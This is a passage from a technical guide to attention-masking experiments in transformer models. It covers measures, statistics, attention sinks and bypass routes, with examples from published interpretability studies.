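To test the first half of this hypothesis, they set the attention weights from the label words to all earlier words to zero, in either the first five or the last five layers. They used GPT2-XL and GPT-J on four classification tasks, with 1,000 test inputs each. Label loyalty is the percentage of inputs for which the predicted label stayed the same. Word loyalty compares the five most probable next words with and without the mask. It is the number of words that appear in both lists, as a percentage of the distinct words in the two lists combined.

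| Model | Layers blocked | Label loyalty | Word loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | first five | 44.03 | 6.30 |
| GPT2-XL | last five | 99.61 | 99.52 |
| GPT-J | first five | 62.13 | 53.77 |
| GPT-J | last five | 99.01 | 97.76 |

Blocking random non-label words had little effect, even in the first five layers. Blocking label words in late layers changed almost nothing, even across more than five layers. Together, these results are good evidence that label words gather something important in the early layers.

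The evidence that the model reads from the label words is weaker, because Wang and colleagues did not mask attention to them. They found only that the attention weights on the label words in later layers correlated with the label the model chose. A separate experiment comes closer to the condition in which the model can't read the sources. They replaced the examples with the stored states of the label words and of formatting words such as "Sentiment:", and GPT-J's accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. The label words' states were not enough without those of the formatting words.

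Kadir and Sonntag tested which prompt positions read from an image. Blocking their selected heads only at the last position had an effect of 0.000, while blocking them only at the question and option tokens had an effect of 0.140, at least as large as blocking them at every position. Through these heads, the question and option tokens gather information from the image, and the last position does not need to read the image directly.

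### Evidence masked in early or late layers

In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the label-word study's method to causal questions. In their benchmark, a model reads a passage and answers five-option questions about what caused an event, what a new action would lead to (an intervention), and what would have happened if the past had been different (a counterfactual). They marked the evidence needed for the answers in 500 randomly chosen items, then blocked the option tokens in Qwen3-4B from attending to that evidence, either in layers 1 to 24 or from layer 25 to the end.

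The early mask lowered accuracy on questions about causes from 0.827 to 0.579. Accuracy on intervention questions stayed at about 0.53, and accuracy on counterfactual questions was also largely unaffected. The late mask did not change accuracy on any of the three question types.

Li and colleagues give no confidence interval, but sampling error can't account for the drop of 0.248. With 500 items, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.19 to 0.30 even if the two runs had used different questions. The experiment has no control mask, so we don't know how much of the drop comes from general damage. The early mask also covers 24 of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers, while the late mask covers only 12. Masking 12 early layers, or masking the same number of other passage tokens as a control, would have made the comparison fairer.

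They conclude that the model answers the other two kinds of question from its general knowledge and makes little use of the evidence. The unchanged score is weak support for this, because the question tokens and the last position could still read the evidence. Deleting the evidence from the passage would be a better test. The conclusion would be sound if accuracy on intervention questions stayed at 0.53, but if it fell, the evidence must have reached the output some other way.

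### Choosing a measure

The choice of measure can determine whether an effect is visible. Accuracy is easy to understand and shows whether the mask matters in practice, but it changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. The logit difference also detects smaller changes. The table shows three invented items, each with two possible answers, where the original answer is correct. Divergence here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the probability of each answer without the mask and q is its probability with the mask.

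| Logit difference | Probability of the original answer | Divergence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 → 5 | 0.9997 → 0.993 | 0.005 | stays right |
| 4 → 1 | 0.98 → 0.73 | 0.24 | stays right |
| 0.5 → −0.5 | 0.62 → 0.38 | 0.12 | becomes wrong |

The first two items each lose three logits and stay correct, while the third loses one and becomes wrong. A mask could therefore remove most of the support for the right answer on easy questions without changing accuracy. Probability is similarly insensitive near 0 and 1, where a large change in the logits barely moves it.

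The logit difference is usually the best main measure when the experimenter can name the original answer and a sensible alternative. It doesn't change when the mask raises or lowers both logits equally. This is useful if the mask only makes the model less certain about formatting, but it can hide a serious failure. If both logits fall by ten, for example, the model may start to write something else entirely, even though the difference is unchanged.

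One item from the label-word study shows this kind of failure. The model predicted the label "World" for a news story both with and without the mask in the first five layers. Without the mask, the most probable next words were "World", "Technology" and "Politics". With the mask, they were a line break, "The" and "Google", so a model writing freely would no longer have produced "World".

Accuracy also does not distinguish between kinds of wrong answer. Das counted descriptions that matched none of the six speakers separately from descriptions of the wrong one. With no intervention, 40.0 per cent of the descriptions from one model, Ultravox, matched no speaker. When heads chosen by one common ranking were used to steer it, that figure rose to 69.7 per cent and accuracy was 1.7 per cent. Most of the errors were therefore descriptions that matched no speaker, although the accuracy figure alone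 might suggest that the heads pointed the model to the wrong speakers.

The rate of changed answers has the opposite problem, because it counts changes that don't make the answer worse. A model might write "Paris, France" instead of "Paris", state a confidence of 84 instead of 85, or replace one wrong option with another. In the label-word study, the early mask changed 56 per cent of GPT2-XL's labels. But with one example per class, the model's average accuracy without the mask was 51.90 per cent, and 15.44 per cent on emotion classification, so many of the changed labels must have been wrong already.

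The rate of changed answers is more useful when compared with the rate under a control mask. If masking the summary token changes 12 per cent of the answers and masking a control token changes 10 per cent, most of the changes are not evidence that the model reads from the summary token. The divergence between output distributions needs the same comparison, because it picks up every change in the probabilities, including shifts between two spellings of the same answer. It also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the model got better or worse.

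### Counting repaired and damaged items

A mask can repair some answers and damage others without changing net accuracy, so it helps to count the two separately. *Back to the Question* does this for Qwen2.5-VL, with five distracting images in each prompt. It calls an item broken if the model answers correctly without the distractors but not with them, and preserved if the model answers correctly both times. An answer counts as correct only if the model chooses the right option in every rotation of the answer order. Five benchmarks yielded 2,323 broken and 4,118 preserved items.

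The study compares four masks in layers 9 to 17, out of 28. The brackets give 95 per cent intervals.

| Mask | Broken items repaired | Preserved items damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else can read the distractors | 56% (54–58) | 5% (4–5) |
| Text after the last image cannot read the distractors | 47% (45–49) | 5% (4–6) |
| The last prompt position cannot read the distractors | 3% (3–4) | 2% (1–2) |
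| No image can read anything before it | 10% (9–12) | 57% (55–58) |

The text after the images works as a set of summary tokens here, but some of the information it gathers is harmful. Stopping the text tokens from attending to the distractors repaired nearly half of the broken items, and hiding the distractors from all other tokens also repaired 92 per cent of those. Stopping only the last position from attending to the distractors repaired few items. This suggests that much of the distractors' harm comes through the text tokens.

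The mask on the last position corrected about 70 wrong answers and made about 80 right answers wrong. Net accuracy would have changed by perhaps ten items out of 6,441, although roughly 150 answers had switched.

Repairs also need a control. Every broken item starts out wrong, so a mask can only repair it or leave it wrong, and even a random disturbance will repair some. The study did not mask unrelated tokens to measure how many. However, the text mask repaired 47 per cent of the broken items in the middle layers, compared with 19 per cent in layers 0 to 8 and only 7 per cent in layers 18 to 27, so random disturbance alone is unlikely to explain the middle-layer result.

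### Sample size and confidence intervals

Each prompt should run in every condition, so that the comparison is within items. Suppose a mask damages b of n items and repairs c. Accuracy falls by (b − c)/n, and the standard error of that drop is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With 200 items, 24 damaged and 8 repaired, accuracy drops by 8 points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 2.6 to 13.4. With 50 items and the same rates, the interval runs from about −2.9 to 18.9, so the experiment could not establish that accuracy fell. Quadrupling the number of items halves the interval's width. A few hundred items are a reasonable minimum for detecting accuracy drops of this size. Tests using the logit difference often require fewer items, because every item contributes a graded value.

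For other measures, the experimenter can use a bootstrap. A program draws n items at random with replacement, calculates the average effect, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of these averages form the interval. *Back to the Question* used 10,000 draws.

The bootstrap should use the difference between the summary token's drop and the control token's drop on each item. Testing each drop against zero and reporting that only the summary token's drop is significant is a mistake, because a drop of 5 points with an interval of 1 to 9 is hardly different from a drop of 4 points with an interval of −1 to 9.

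Items that share a passage or template are not independent, so the bootstrap should resample whole groups. Das had six trials from each recording and resampled recordings rather than trials. An interval over items also does not show how far a result carries over to other tasks. In *Back to the Question*, the mask that stopped images from reading earlier content repaired 10 per cent of the broken items overall, with an interval of 9 to 12. It repaired 4 per cent on one benchmark and 53 per cent on another. The first benchmark dominated the total because it supplied more than half of the broken items.

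Resampling items doesn't account for the variation that comes from which random heads were drawn. The usual remedy is to draw many random sets and rank the effect of the selected heads among theirs. If the selected heads have a larger effect than all R random sets, the p-value is 1/(R + 1). *HeadMem* (2026), which masks heads that help a model find information in long texts, uses ten random sets, so the lowest possible p-value in this test would be 0.09. With twenty sets it would be 0.048, and with 250 it would be 0.004.

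A small p-value or a narrow interval is not enough to single out a head. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) measured how far an instruction shifts each head's attention towards a passage. One head shifted by 0.155, with an interval of 0.149 to 0.160. But 94 of the 96 heads tested had a statistically significant shift, and this one ranked only at the 91.7th percentile of 72 control heads.

### Choosing the best layer after the fact

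A sweep over layers tests many windows, so one may show a drop by chance. If 29 independent windows had no effect and each had a 5 per cent chance of appearing significant, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 77 per cent. Overlapping windows give correlated results, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5 per cent.

A simple correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Holm's method, which is slightly less strict, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Kadir and Sonntag used it for their twelve ways of selecting heads. With 250 random sets, the correction raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.004 to 0.048. With 20 sets, it would have raised it from 0.048 to 0.57, so no result could have been significant.

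Another solution is to run the same 29 windows on each of 19 control tokens and record each token's largest drop across the windows. This gives the summary token and each control the same number of chances to produce a large drop by luck. If the summary token's largest drop exceeds all 19 of the controls' largest drops, the p-value is 0.05, provided the control tokens are comparable to it. The size of the summary token's largest drop is still exaggerated, so the experimenter has to measure it again on new prompts.

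## When the summary token also absorbs spare attention

Masking a summary token can damage the output even if the model uses no information from it. Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head that matches nothing in the text still has to put its attention somewhere. If the summary token normally receives this spare attention, masking it shifts that attention to tokens that the head would otherwise give little weight. Few ordinary tokens receive as much spare attention, so it is hard to find a good control token to mask for comparison.

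### Where spare attention goes

Tokens that receive spare attention are called attention sinks. In language models the sink is usually the first token, which many tokenisers set to a BOS (beginning of sequence) marker. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that this token's value vector is close to zero. A head that puts 95 per cent of its attention there therefore has very little output.

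The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes the sum-to-one rule as a widely discussed explanation for sinks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) tests it on an artificial task in which a head has to act only at a trigger token. The paper proves that a one-layer softmax model can do this task well only if all non-trigger positions attend strongly to a sink. In a trained model, attention from every position except the trigger went almost entirely to the first token. A second model with ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to 1, did the task about as well, and its weights on the first token stayed near zero.

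A sink can be a token other than BOS and can occur after the first position. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped BOS with the token at position 16. BOS remained a sink there, and so did the first position, where a measure of sink strength for Llama-2-7B fell only from 0.93 to 0.92. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports first-position sinks in models that have no BOS token. Any token at the start of the text, including a summary token, is therefore likely to receive spare attention.

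### Why the first token holds nothing about the rest of the text

Under the causal mask, the first position can attend only to itself. The softmax over one logit is always 1, so the head's output is the token's own value vector. The MLP then adds an update computed from that position's state alone. The same is true at every layer, so the first token's final state depends only on which token it is. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes the asymmetry that every later position can read the first token without the first token reading any of them.

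If the first token is BOS, its state is the same for every prompt, so masking it can't remove information about the input. Masking it can still harm the model's performance considerably. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing BOS substantially degraded models trained to rely on it, although many of the heads that attend mainly to BOS are redundant.

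There are two exceptions. In a model without BOS, the first token is an ordinary word, and masking it hides which word it was. A compression embedding can also hold information even when it comes first, because an optimiser stored that information in it before the model ran.

### The first-position check in factual recall

Geva and colleagues included the first position in their masks. To measure how much this contributed to their results, they repeated the knockout without masking that position.

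With the first position open, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60 to 40 per cent. Blocking the tokens outside the subject in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J had reduced the probability by about 20 per cent, but now reduced it by less than 5 per cent. The two peaks remained, so the conclusion that the last position takes in the relation before the subject still holds. But attributing the whole 20 per cent drop to lost information about the relation would have overestimated that effect at least fourfold.

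Some of the extra damage could come from lost information, since the first token is sometimes part of the subject's name, but another measurement suggests that this accounts for little of it. In the normal run, the update from GPT-J's attention modules ranked the answer highest in at least one layer for 76.7 per cent of the sentences. When the last position could read only the first token, the update never ranked the answer highest. The first token alone evidently does not supply the answer, though it may still help the model to use other tokens.

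When the relation came before the subject, and so included the first position, blocking attention to it did more damage, and the damage was spread more evenly over the layers. A drop of similar size at every layer may therefore be a sign that the block displaced spare attention, while blocking information tends to produce a peak.

### A compression embedding in first position

The compression embedding studied by Tarasov and colleagues is the closest published case to a test of a summary token that is also an attention sink. It sits at position 0 and draws 20 to 60 per cent of the attention in some middle and later layers.

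They used HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model chooses the most likely of four endings for a short passage. For each item, they optimised an embedding until the model could reproduce the passage from it, then placed the embedding before the passage in the prompt. The model did not need the embedding, since it still had the full passage, but adding it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 61.9 to 40.8 per cent. Random guessing would give 25 per cent.

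They then masked the attention logits for position 0 and measured HellaSwag accuracy and reconstruction accuracy, which is the share of the passage's tokens that the model predicts correctly from the embedding and the true preceding tokens. They applied the mask to the model's 32 layers in three ways: one layer at a time, cumulatively from the first layer, and cumulatively from the last.

With single-layer masks, only the early layers mattered much for reconstruction. Masking any of the late layers with the most attention had little effect on either measure. Masking an early layer left HellaSwag accuracy unchanged or raised it slightly towards its normal level.

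The forward cumulative mask brought HellaSwag accuracy back to the uncompressed level after covering only the first several layers. The later layers could still read the embedding, so reading it there is not enough to cause the harm. Reconstruction got steadily worse as this mask grew. With the reverse mask, HellaSwag accuracy stayed near its reduced level until the mask had covered most of the network and reached the early layers, so reading the embedding in the early layers was enough to cause nearly all the harm.

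Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the heavy attention in later layers results from the compression and does not cause the lost accuracy. The two cumulative schedules support this well. Single-layer masks alone would not have, because when one late layer was masked, another might have compensated for it.

General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the loss of reconstruction, since the same masks did not lower HellaSwag accuracy. But ranking four endings is easier than predicting every token exactly, so a mild disturbance might impair reconstruction without changing the ranking.

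It is less clear which positions read the embedding, because the mask hid position 0 from both the passage tokens and the ending tokens. The embedding may alter the passage tokens' states in the early layers, and the ending tokens then read those states. To test whether the output positions read the embedding directly, the experimenter would have to mask position 0 only in those positions' rows.

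The attention figures suggest that the embedding partly takes over the role of BOS, though how much varies widely between models. The table shows the average share of attention from later positions to position 0. The correlation measures how similarly the two shares vary from layer to layer.

| Model | Embedding at position 0 | BOS at position 0, no embedding | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
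| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 71% | 0.41 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 37% | 24% | 0.83 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 50% | 56% | 0.95 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8% | 61% | 0.05 |

In SmolLM2 and Pythia, the embedding draws attention in mostthe same layers as BOS normally does, as expected of an attention sink. In Gemma, it hardly acts as a sink. The knockout results for Pythia and SmolLM2 agreed with those for Llama, so the gap between the attention the embedding receives and its effect does not depend on how closely it resembles BOS.

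Masking so much attention in the late layers had little effect. One likely reason is that the prompts also contained BOS, now just after the embedding. BOS can remain a sink when it moves, so it may have taken up the attention that the mask freed. Tarasov and colleagues did not measure where that attention went.

They tried removing BOS to see whether the two sinks interfered with each other. In a smaller sample of texts, removing it raised the number of tokens an embedding could encode for Llama-3.1-8B from 1,064 to 1,412 and reduced the embedding's share of attention from 38 to 19 per cent. If the two tokens simply competed for spare attention, the embedding's share should have risen. Removing BOS made little difference in the other three model families.

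### Keeping another sink open

If the summary token comes later in the text, the easiest precaution is to leave BOS out of every masked group, including the source and control tokens. If the summary token comes first, the prompt needs another token that can serve as a sink, and the attention weights under the mask will show whether it does. A compression embedding should be optimised with BOS already in the prompt, because adding BOS afterwards changes the conditions under which the embedding was fitted.

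*How Language Models Process Negation* takes the idea furthest, because its ablation leaves only the first token and the query's own token visible. In six models, these two tokens received between 63.9 and 79.5 per cent of the attention from the last prompt position, averaged over layers and heads, so the ablation moves only about a fifth to a third of it.

The prompts had the form "An animal that is not an amphibian is", and accuracy was how often a suitable answer scored higher than an unsuitable one such as "frog". In Llama-3.1-8B, applying the ablation at the last position sharply lowered accuracy in a window around layer 14, raised it around layer 17, and had little effect in much later layers. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce this pattern, especially the rise in accuracy.

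The ablation, applied from a middle or late layer to the end of the network, raised Llama's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent and Mistral-7B's from 45.2 to 65.9 per cent. These results use the best starting layer, which was chosen on the same prompts, so they probably overstate the gain a little.

The experimenter can also use the ablation to test a summary token by running it twice, once as described and once with the summary token visible. If accuracy collapses in the first run and recovers in the second, the summary token and the position's own state are enough at those layers. Both runs leave the first token visible, so a missing attention sink can't explain the difference.

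A model may also form a new sink by itself. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) found that when the sinks in vision transformers were masked, other tokens took over their role. If a mask applies to all positions, a new sink could hide the damage the mask causes. A new sink is less likely to form if the mask applies only to the output positions, because the states of earlier prompt tokens cannot change, but at later layers the altered queries may still favour a different token.

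### Comparing with an empty token

The experimenter can also replace the summary token with one that has no useful content. Tarasov and colleagues did this on MMLU, with five worked examples in each prompt. Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.2 per cent without an embedding and 62.7 per cent with a random one. With an embedding optimised to reproduce the whole prompt, it scored zero and gave no valid answers. The drop in score therefore comes from the content optimised into the embedding, not from an unfamiliar vector at position 0.

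That experiment compares the tokens without masking them. Adding the mask makes it possible to split a drop into lost information and displaced attention. Suppose a model scores 90 per cent with the summary token and 62 per cent with an empty token in its place. With the summary token masked for all later positions in every layer and head, it scores 55 per cent. Masking the empty token in the same way must also give 55 per cent, since nothing after that position can tell the two tokens apart. The full drop is then

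90 − 55 = (90 − 62) + (62 − 55)

Of the 35 points, 28 come from the missing information. The other 7 come from losing a place for spare attention and anything else that any token in that position would supply.

If the empty token draws much less attention than the summary token, the model has already lost part of its sink before any masking, and the 28 points include some of that damage. The experimenter should therefore compare the two tokens' attention weights before relying on the split. If the mask covers only some layers, the two masked scores can differ, so the experimenter has to measure both and subtract the empty token's drop from the summary token's.

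### Keeping the weight and replacing the value

Replacing the summary token's value vector at one layer with its mean over many prompts does not change where the spare attention goes at that layer. For an ordinary BOS token, the replacement has no effect because the value is the same in every prompt. This is the correct result, since the token carries no information about the input.

If a summary token is also an attention sink, replacing its value with the mean is better than replacing it with zero, because later layers may rely on the constant part of the value, as they seem to in the robot model π0.5.

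If masking lowers the score but mean replacement in the same rows, heads and layers does not, displaced attention is the more likely cause of the drop.

### Turning a sink into a summary

In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) make the attention sink, BOS, carry information about the prompt, which it normally can't do. While the model processes the prompt, they set every entry in the first row of the causal mask to 0 at one chosen layer, so BOS can read the whole prompt at that layer, including any image. All other rows stay causal, the model's parameters don't change, and the model generates the answer in the usual way.

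The change makes BOS specific to the prompt. Zhu and colleagues took 500 prompts and tried to match each BOS state to the average state of the other tokens in the same prompt. Random guessing would be right 0.2 per cent of the time. At the best layer, the match was right for 68 per cent of prompts in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97 per cent in Qwen3-VL-8B. Without the intervention, the BOS state hardly varied between prompts.

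Later positions also attended less to BOS, by 2 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 52 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Most of the freed attention went to the image in the Gemma models, and to the question and instruction in Qwen3-VL. Average accuracy rose by 3.6 points over the best competing method in Llama and by 1.4 points in Qwen3-VL, so the size of the attention shift does not predict the gain.

These gains may come from the model reading the summary at BOS or from increased attention to the original prompt. Zhu and colleagues consider both explanations compatible with their measurements. Masking BOS would not separate them well, because it removes the summary and also moves more attention to the prompt. A better test would keep the BOS key but replace its value with the BOS value from another prompt, at the layers above the intervention. If accuracy fell to its usual level, the gain would depend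 on the summary's contents. A fall below that level would be harder to interpret, since the wrong summary might itself cause errors.

The method also breaks an assumption of other knockout experiments, that later tokens cannot affect earlier ones. After the chosen layer, BOS contains information from the end of the prompt, and any earlier position can read that information from BOS. In this model, changing the last prompt token can therefore change the states of earlier tokens even when the mask works correctly.

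### Models with a learned sink

Some models no longer need a token for spare attention. In OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, as *Heads of Security* (2026) describes, each head has an additional logit b, learned in training, that belongs to no token. It takes part in the softmax, and the model then discards its share without rescaling the rest. If Z is the sum of exp(ℓⱼ) over the real keys, the weight on key j is

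exp(ℓⱼ) / (Z + exp(b))

The weights on real tokens now sum to less than 1. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as multiplying the ordinary softmax weights by a gate between 0 and 1,

g = σ(log Z − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The gate closes when none of the logits is high compared with b.

Masking the summary token in such a head removes its term from Z, which closes the gate further. The remaining weights are still divided by 1 − aₛ, where aₛ is now the summary token's weight with the sink term included. The learned sink's share grows by the same factor, so part of the freed attention goes to the sink and adds nothing to the output. The head behaves as if the text contained an extra token with a value of zero that the mask can never remove.

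The table shows the earlier head with logits 2, 1 and 0 and values 4, 1 and 0, plus a learned sink with b = 1. The first key is the summary token.

| | Ordinary head | Head with a learned sink |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the summary token | 0.665 | 0.534 |
| Output without intervention | 2.906 | 2.334 |
| Output with the logit masked | 0.731 | 0.422 |
| Output with the weight set to zero | 0.245 | 0.197 |

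The difference between masking and zeroing, which measures the effect of redistributed attention, falls from 0.486 to 0.226, and a larger b would reduce it further. This makes a drop after masking somewhat easier to interpret in GPT-OSS than in a model with ordinary attention, although later layers can still respond to the change in unexpected ways.

Two of the code checks also have different expected results. The real tokens' weights in a masked row should not sum to 1, and a row with every real key masked gives an output of 0 instead of an undefined result, because exp(b) keeps the denominator above zero.

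A gate applied after attention does not have the same effect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, describes a design that multiplies each head's output by a gate computed from the state at the query position. Training with this gate reduced the average attention on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, so the model relies much less on a sink. But masking a logit doesn't change the gate at that layer, because the gate is computed from the query's state. The softmax still redistributes all the freed attention among the remaining tokens, and their contributions are multiplied by the same gate values as before.

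## When masking changes nothing: other routes to the same information

Suppose an experimenter stops the output positions from reading the summary token in layers 10 to 20. The code passes its tests, and the model gives the same answers as before. The model may not use the token, or the information may have reached the output by a path that the mask leaves open, called a bypass route. Experiments on language and vision-language models have found such routes around tokens that clearly mattered, so a null result needs more tests before it counts as evidence that the model doesn't use the token.

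### Four kinds of bypass route

The paths below are all open when the mask covers only the edges from the output positions to the summary token in a range of layers, such as 10 to 20.

| Bypass route | Path |
|---|---|
| Reading in an unmasked layer | summary token → output position (layer 8) |
| Relay through a token in between | summary token → later prompt token (layer 12) → output position (layer 15) |
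| Reading the sources | source token → output position (layer 14) |
| Compensation | information left at the output position → head or MLP (layer 25) that now adds more to the answer's score, or subtracts less |

Masking attention to the summary token at layer 10 doesn't remove what an output position already read from it at layer 8. The position can also read the token later, at layer 22, if the mask doesn't cover that layer.

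A relay uses two different layers, and a model with 62 layers has 1,891 such pairs. With 100 tokens between the summary token and the output, there are 189,100 possible two-step relays, not counting the choice of attention heads. Most of them probably carry nothing useful, but masking the direct edge blocks none of them.

Information from the source tokens can also reach the output indirectly, through any later token that has attended to them. Masking the sources only in the attention rows of the output positions leaves this path open.

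Unlike the other three, compensation can't supply information about the prompt by itself. A head or MLP at layer 25 can only use information that arrived over an open edge, or the model's general knowledge. Compensation can make a partial loss look smaller, but it can't recover the contents of a text after the mask has closed every path from that text.

### A confidence signal in a long prompt

Kumaran and colleagues wanted to know when a model computes the confidence it states. It might compute it at the last prompt token, once the prompt has asked for a rating, which they call just-in-time computation. Or it might compute it right after the answer, store it at the newline that follows, and retrieve it later, which they call cached retrieval.

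The paper's main prompt gives Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and the model's own earlier answer. The instructions come after the newline and list ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ends with a colon, more than a hundred tokens after the newline.

Before masking anything, the researchers changed the newline's state in four ways. One was steering. They averaged the newline's state over 25 high-confidence trials, subtracted its average over 25 low-confidence trials, and added a scaled copy of the difference to the newline's state in new prompts. This raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting the copy instead lowered it. Steering worked best at layers 21 to 25 for the newline and at layers 30 to 35 for the final colon.

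In the patching test, they replaced the embeddings of the answer tokens with averages from other trials, which changed the first token of the rating in every high-confidence trial they tested. They then restored the newline's normal state at a single layer, which recovered 24.3 per cent of the lost confidence at layer 25. Restoring the next token recovered none. In a third test, replacing the newline's state with an average over many trials partly disrupted the ratings.

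The swaps are the most specific of these tests. Putting the newline's state from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, and the opposite swap raised it. Both shifts were larger than the change caused by swapping states between trials of equal confidence. If the newline held only the content of the answer, the confidence of the trial its state came from shouldn't have mattered.

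All this shows that the newline's state influences the rating, but not which positions read it. So Kumaran and colleagues masked the edge from the final colon to the newline. This changed no more ratings than the control, which hid the token after the newline and changed about 10 per cent of them.

On the same prompt where masking changes nothing, replacing the newline's state with one from another run changes the rating, so information does leave the newline. It must be able to travel over other attention edges, most likely through the instruction tokens. When Kumaran and colleagues hid the newline from every later token, 20 per cent of the ratings changed. A fair control for that figure would also hide another token from every later position, since the 10 per cent comes from masking a single row.

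They also closed all but one of the routes from a token. Hiding the last token of the answer from everything after it changed 50 per cent of the ratings, but only 20 per cent changed when the newline could still read that token. Hiding all the answer tokens changed 70 per cent of the ratings, and 40 per cent when the newline could still read them. The newline can evidently pass on much of what later tokens need from the answer, even though masking its direct edge to the final colon has no visible effect.

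### The same signal in a short prompt

To reduce the number of possible relays, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the long instructions with a single line asking for a digit from 0 to 9. They ran 500 trials, masking 12 layers at a time. The layers in the table are the centres of the windows with the largest effect.

| Reading position | Hidden tokens | Ratings changed | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final colon | newline | about 21% | 30–36 |
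| Final colon | question and answer | about 10% | no clear peak |
| Final colon | token after the newline (control) | about 10% | no clear peak |
| Newline | answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

The newline's effect is 11 percentage points larger than the control's. With 500 trials, the 95 per cent interval would be roughly 7 to 15 points even if the two runs had used different questions. Picking the peak from a sweep exaggerates it a little, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

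The layers suggest that the newline first reads the answer and the final colon then reads the newline. The layer numbers are only approximate, because the 12-layer windows centred on layers 25 and 33 overlap. The order of the two peaks is more credible than the exact numbers because it agrees with the steering results.

The short-prompt result shows that the final colon can read the confidence signal directly. It does not prove that relays caused the null result with the long prompt, because the prompts also differ in wording and type of rating. The swaps and the mask on all later tokens are better evidence of relays, since both used the long prompt.

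### Whether the last token also computes confidence

Hiding the question and answer from the final colon changed no more ratings than the control did, with either prompt, and Kumaran and colleagues conclude from this that their masks "rule out just-in-time computation". But the newline stayed visible in those runs. A model that can either fetch a stored rating or work one out from the answer would produce the same null result, because it could still fetch the stored rating from the newline.

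The newline test also lacks a condition that hides the newline, the question and the answer from the final colon together. With the short prompt, masking only the newline left about 79 per cent of the ratings unchanged, but the question and answer were still visible. If hiding all three changed about 21 per cent of the ratings, direct reading of the answer would add little. If it changed 50 per cent, the final colon could evidently use the question and answer when it has no stored signal.

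The masks also left other routes open. With the short prompt, each mask covered only 12 of the 62 layers, so the final colon could read the answer in the other 50. With the long prompt, the masks covered all layers, but the instruction tokens could still read the answer and pass it on. Kumaran and colleagues warn that information may have moved before the masked layers, and that null results from this method should be interpreted with caution.

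The swaps are better evidence for their view than the null result. The original question and answer stay in the prompt during a swap, so if the model always computed confidence afresh at the final colon, the result there would probably not have followed the swapped-in state. It did, at least in part, so cached retrieval contributes to the rating. The null result also shows that direct attention from the final colon to the question and answer is unnecessary while the newline is available. Elsewhere in the paper, Kumaran and colleagues call cached retrieval "the dominant rather than the sole computational pathway", which fits the evidence better than saying that computing confidence afresh is impossible.

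Another case of redundancy appeared in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before the answer. Replacing the newline's state with an average had no more effect than doing so at the control token, although patching and swapping that state did change the stated confidence. A probe could decode confidence about as well from the last token of the reasoning as from the newline. When removing a state has no effect but inserting a different one changes the output, the model probably has another copy of the information.

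### Two routes from a shape to an answer

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sharma and colleagues (2026) blocked two routes separately and then together. They showed the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked, for example, "What is the letter inside the star?" The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the model predicts the letter at the colon.

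The word "star" acts as an untrained summary token. At that position, 16 heads in layers 15 to 21 match the word against the image and store which panel contains the star. Gandikota and colleagues call this information a pointer because it gives the letter's location, not the letter itself. When they copied in the outputs of these heads from a prompt where the requested shape was in another panel, the model named the letter in that other panel 85.9 per cent of the time. Copying the outputs of random heads almost never had this effect.

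The seven tokens between the shape word and the final colon are the question mark, the word "Answer" and the markers that end the user's turn and start the model's. Gandikota and colleagues used only prompts that the model answered correctly without a mask, and measured how often it kept its answer when the mask was applied.

| Token hidden | Positions that can't read it | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|
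| Shape word | final colon | 99.7% |
| Shape word | the seven tokens in between | 90.6% |
| Shape word | both | 25.3% |
| Token before the shape word (control) | all later tokens | 99.9% |

If the letters are available at the final colon but the right panel is not, the model has a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly, and accuracy under the double mask is about that low. Masking only the direct edge lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, masking only the relay lowers it by 9.4, and masking both lowers it by 74.7. The effect of masking the direct edge therefore depends on whether the relay is open. When the seven tokens can't attend to the shape word, masking the direct edge lowers accuracy by 65.3 points instead of 0.3.

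The model also uses the direct edge in normal runs. Gandikota and colleagues found 16 relay heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23, that bring the pointer to the final colon. They left these heads' attention weights unchanged and replaced only the value vectors the heads read from a single token. When the values at the shape word came from the other prompt, the model followed that prompt's pointer in 47.3 per cent of cases. The figure was 9.9 per cent for the question mark and at most 0.2 per cent for any other single token. So the relay heads get the pointer mainly from the shape word through the direct edge, even though removing that edge has almost no effect.

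A search for a single relay token would also have failed. Copying the whole state of any one of the seven tokens from the other prompt never changed the answer, although the seven together keep nearly all the answers right when the direct edge is masked. The pointer seems to be spread over several of them.

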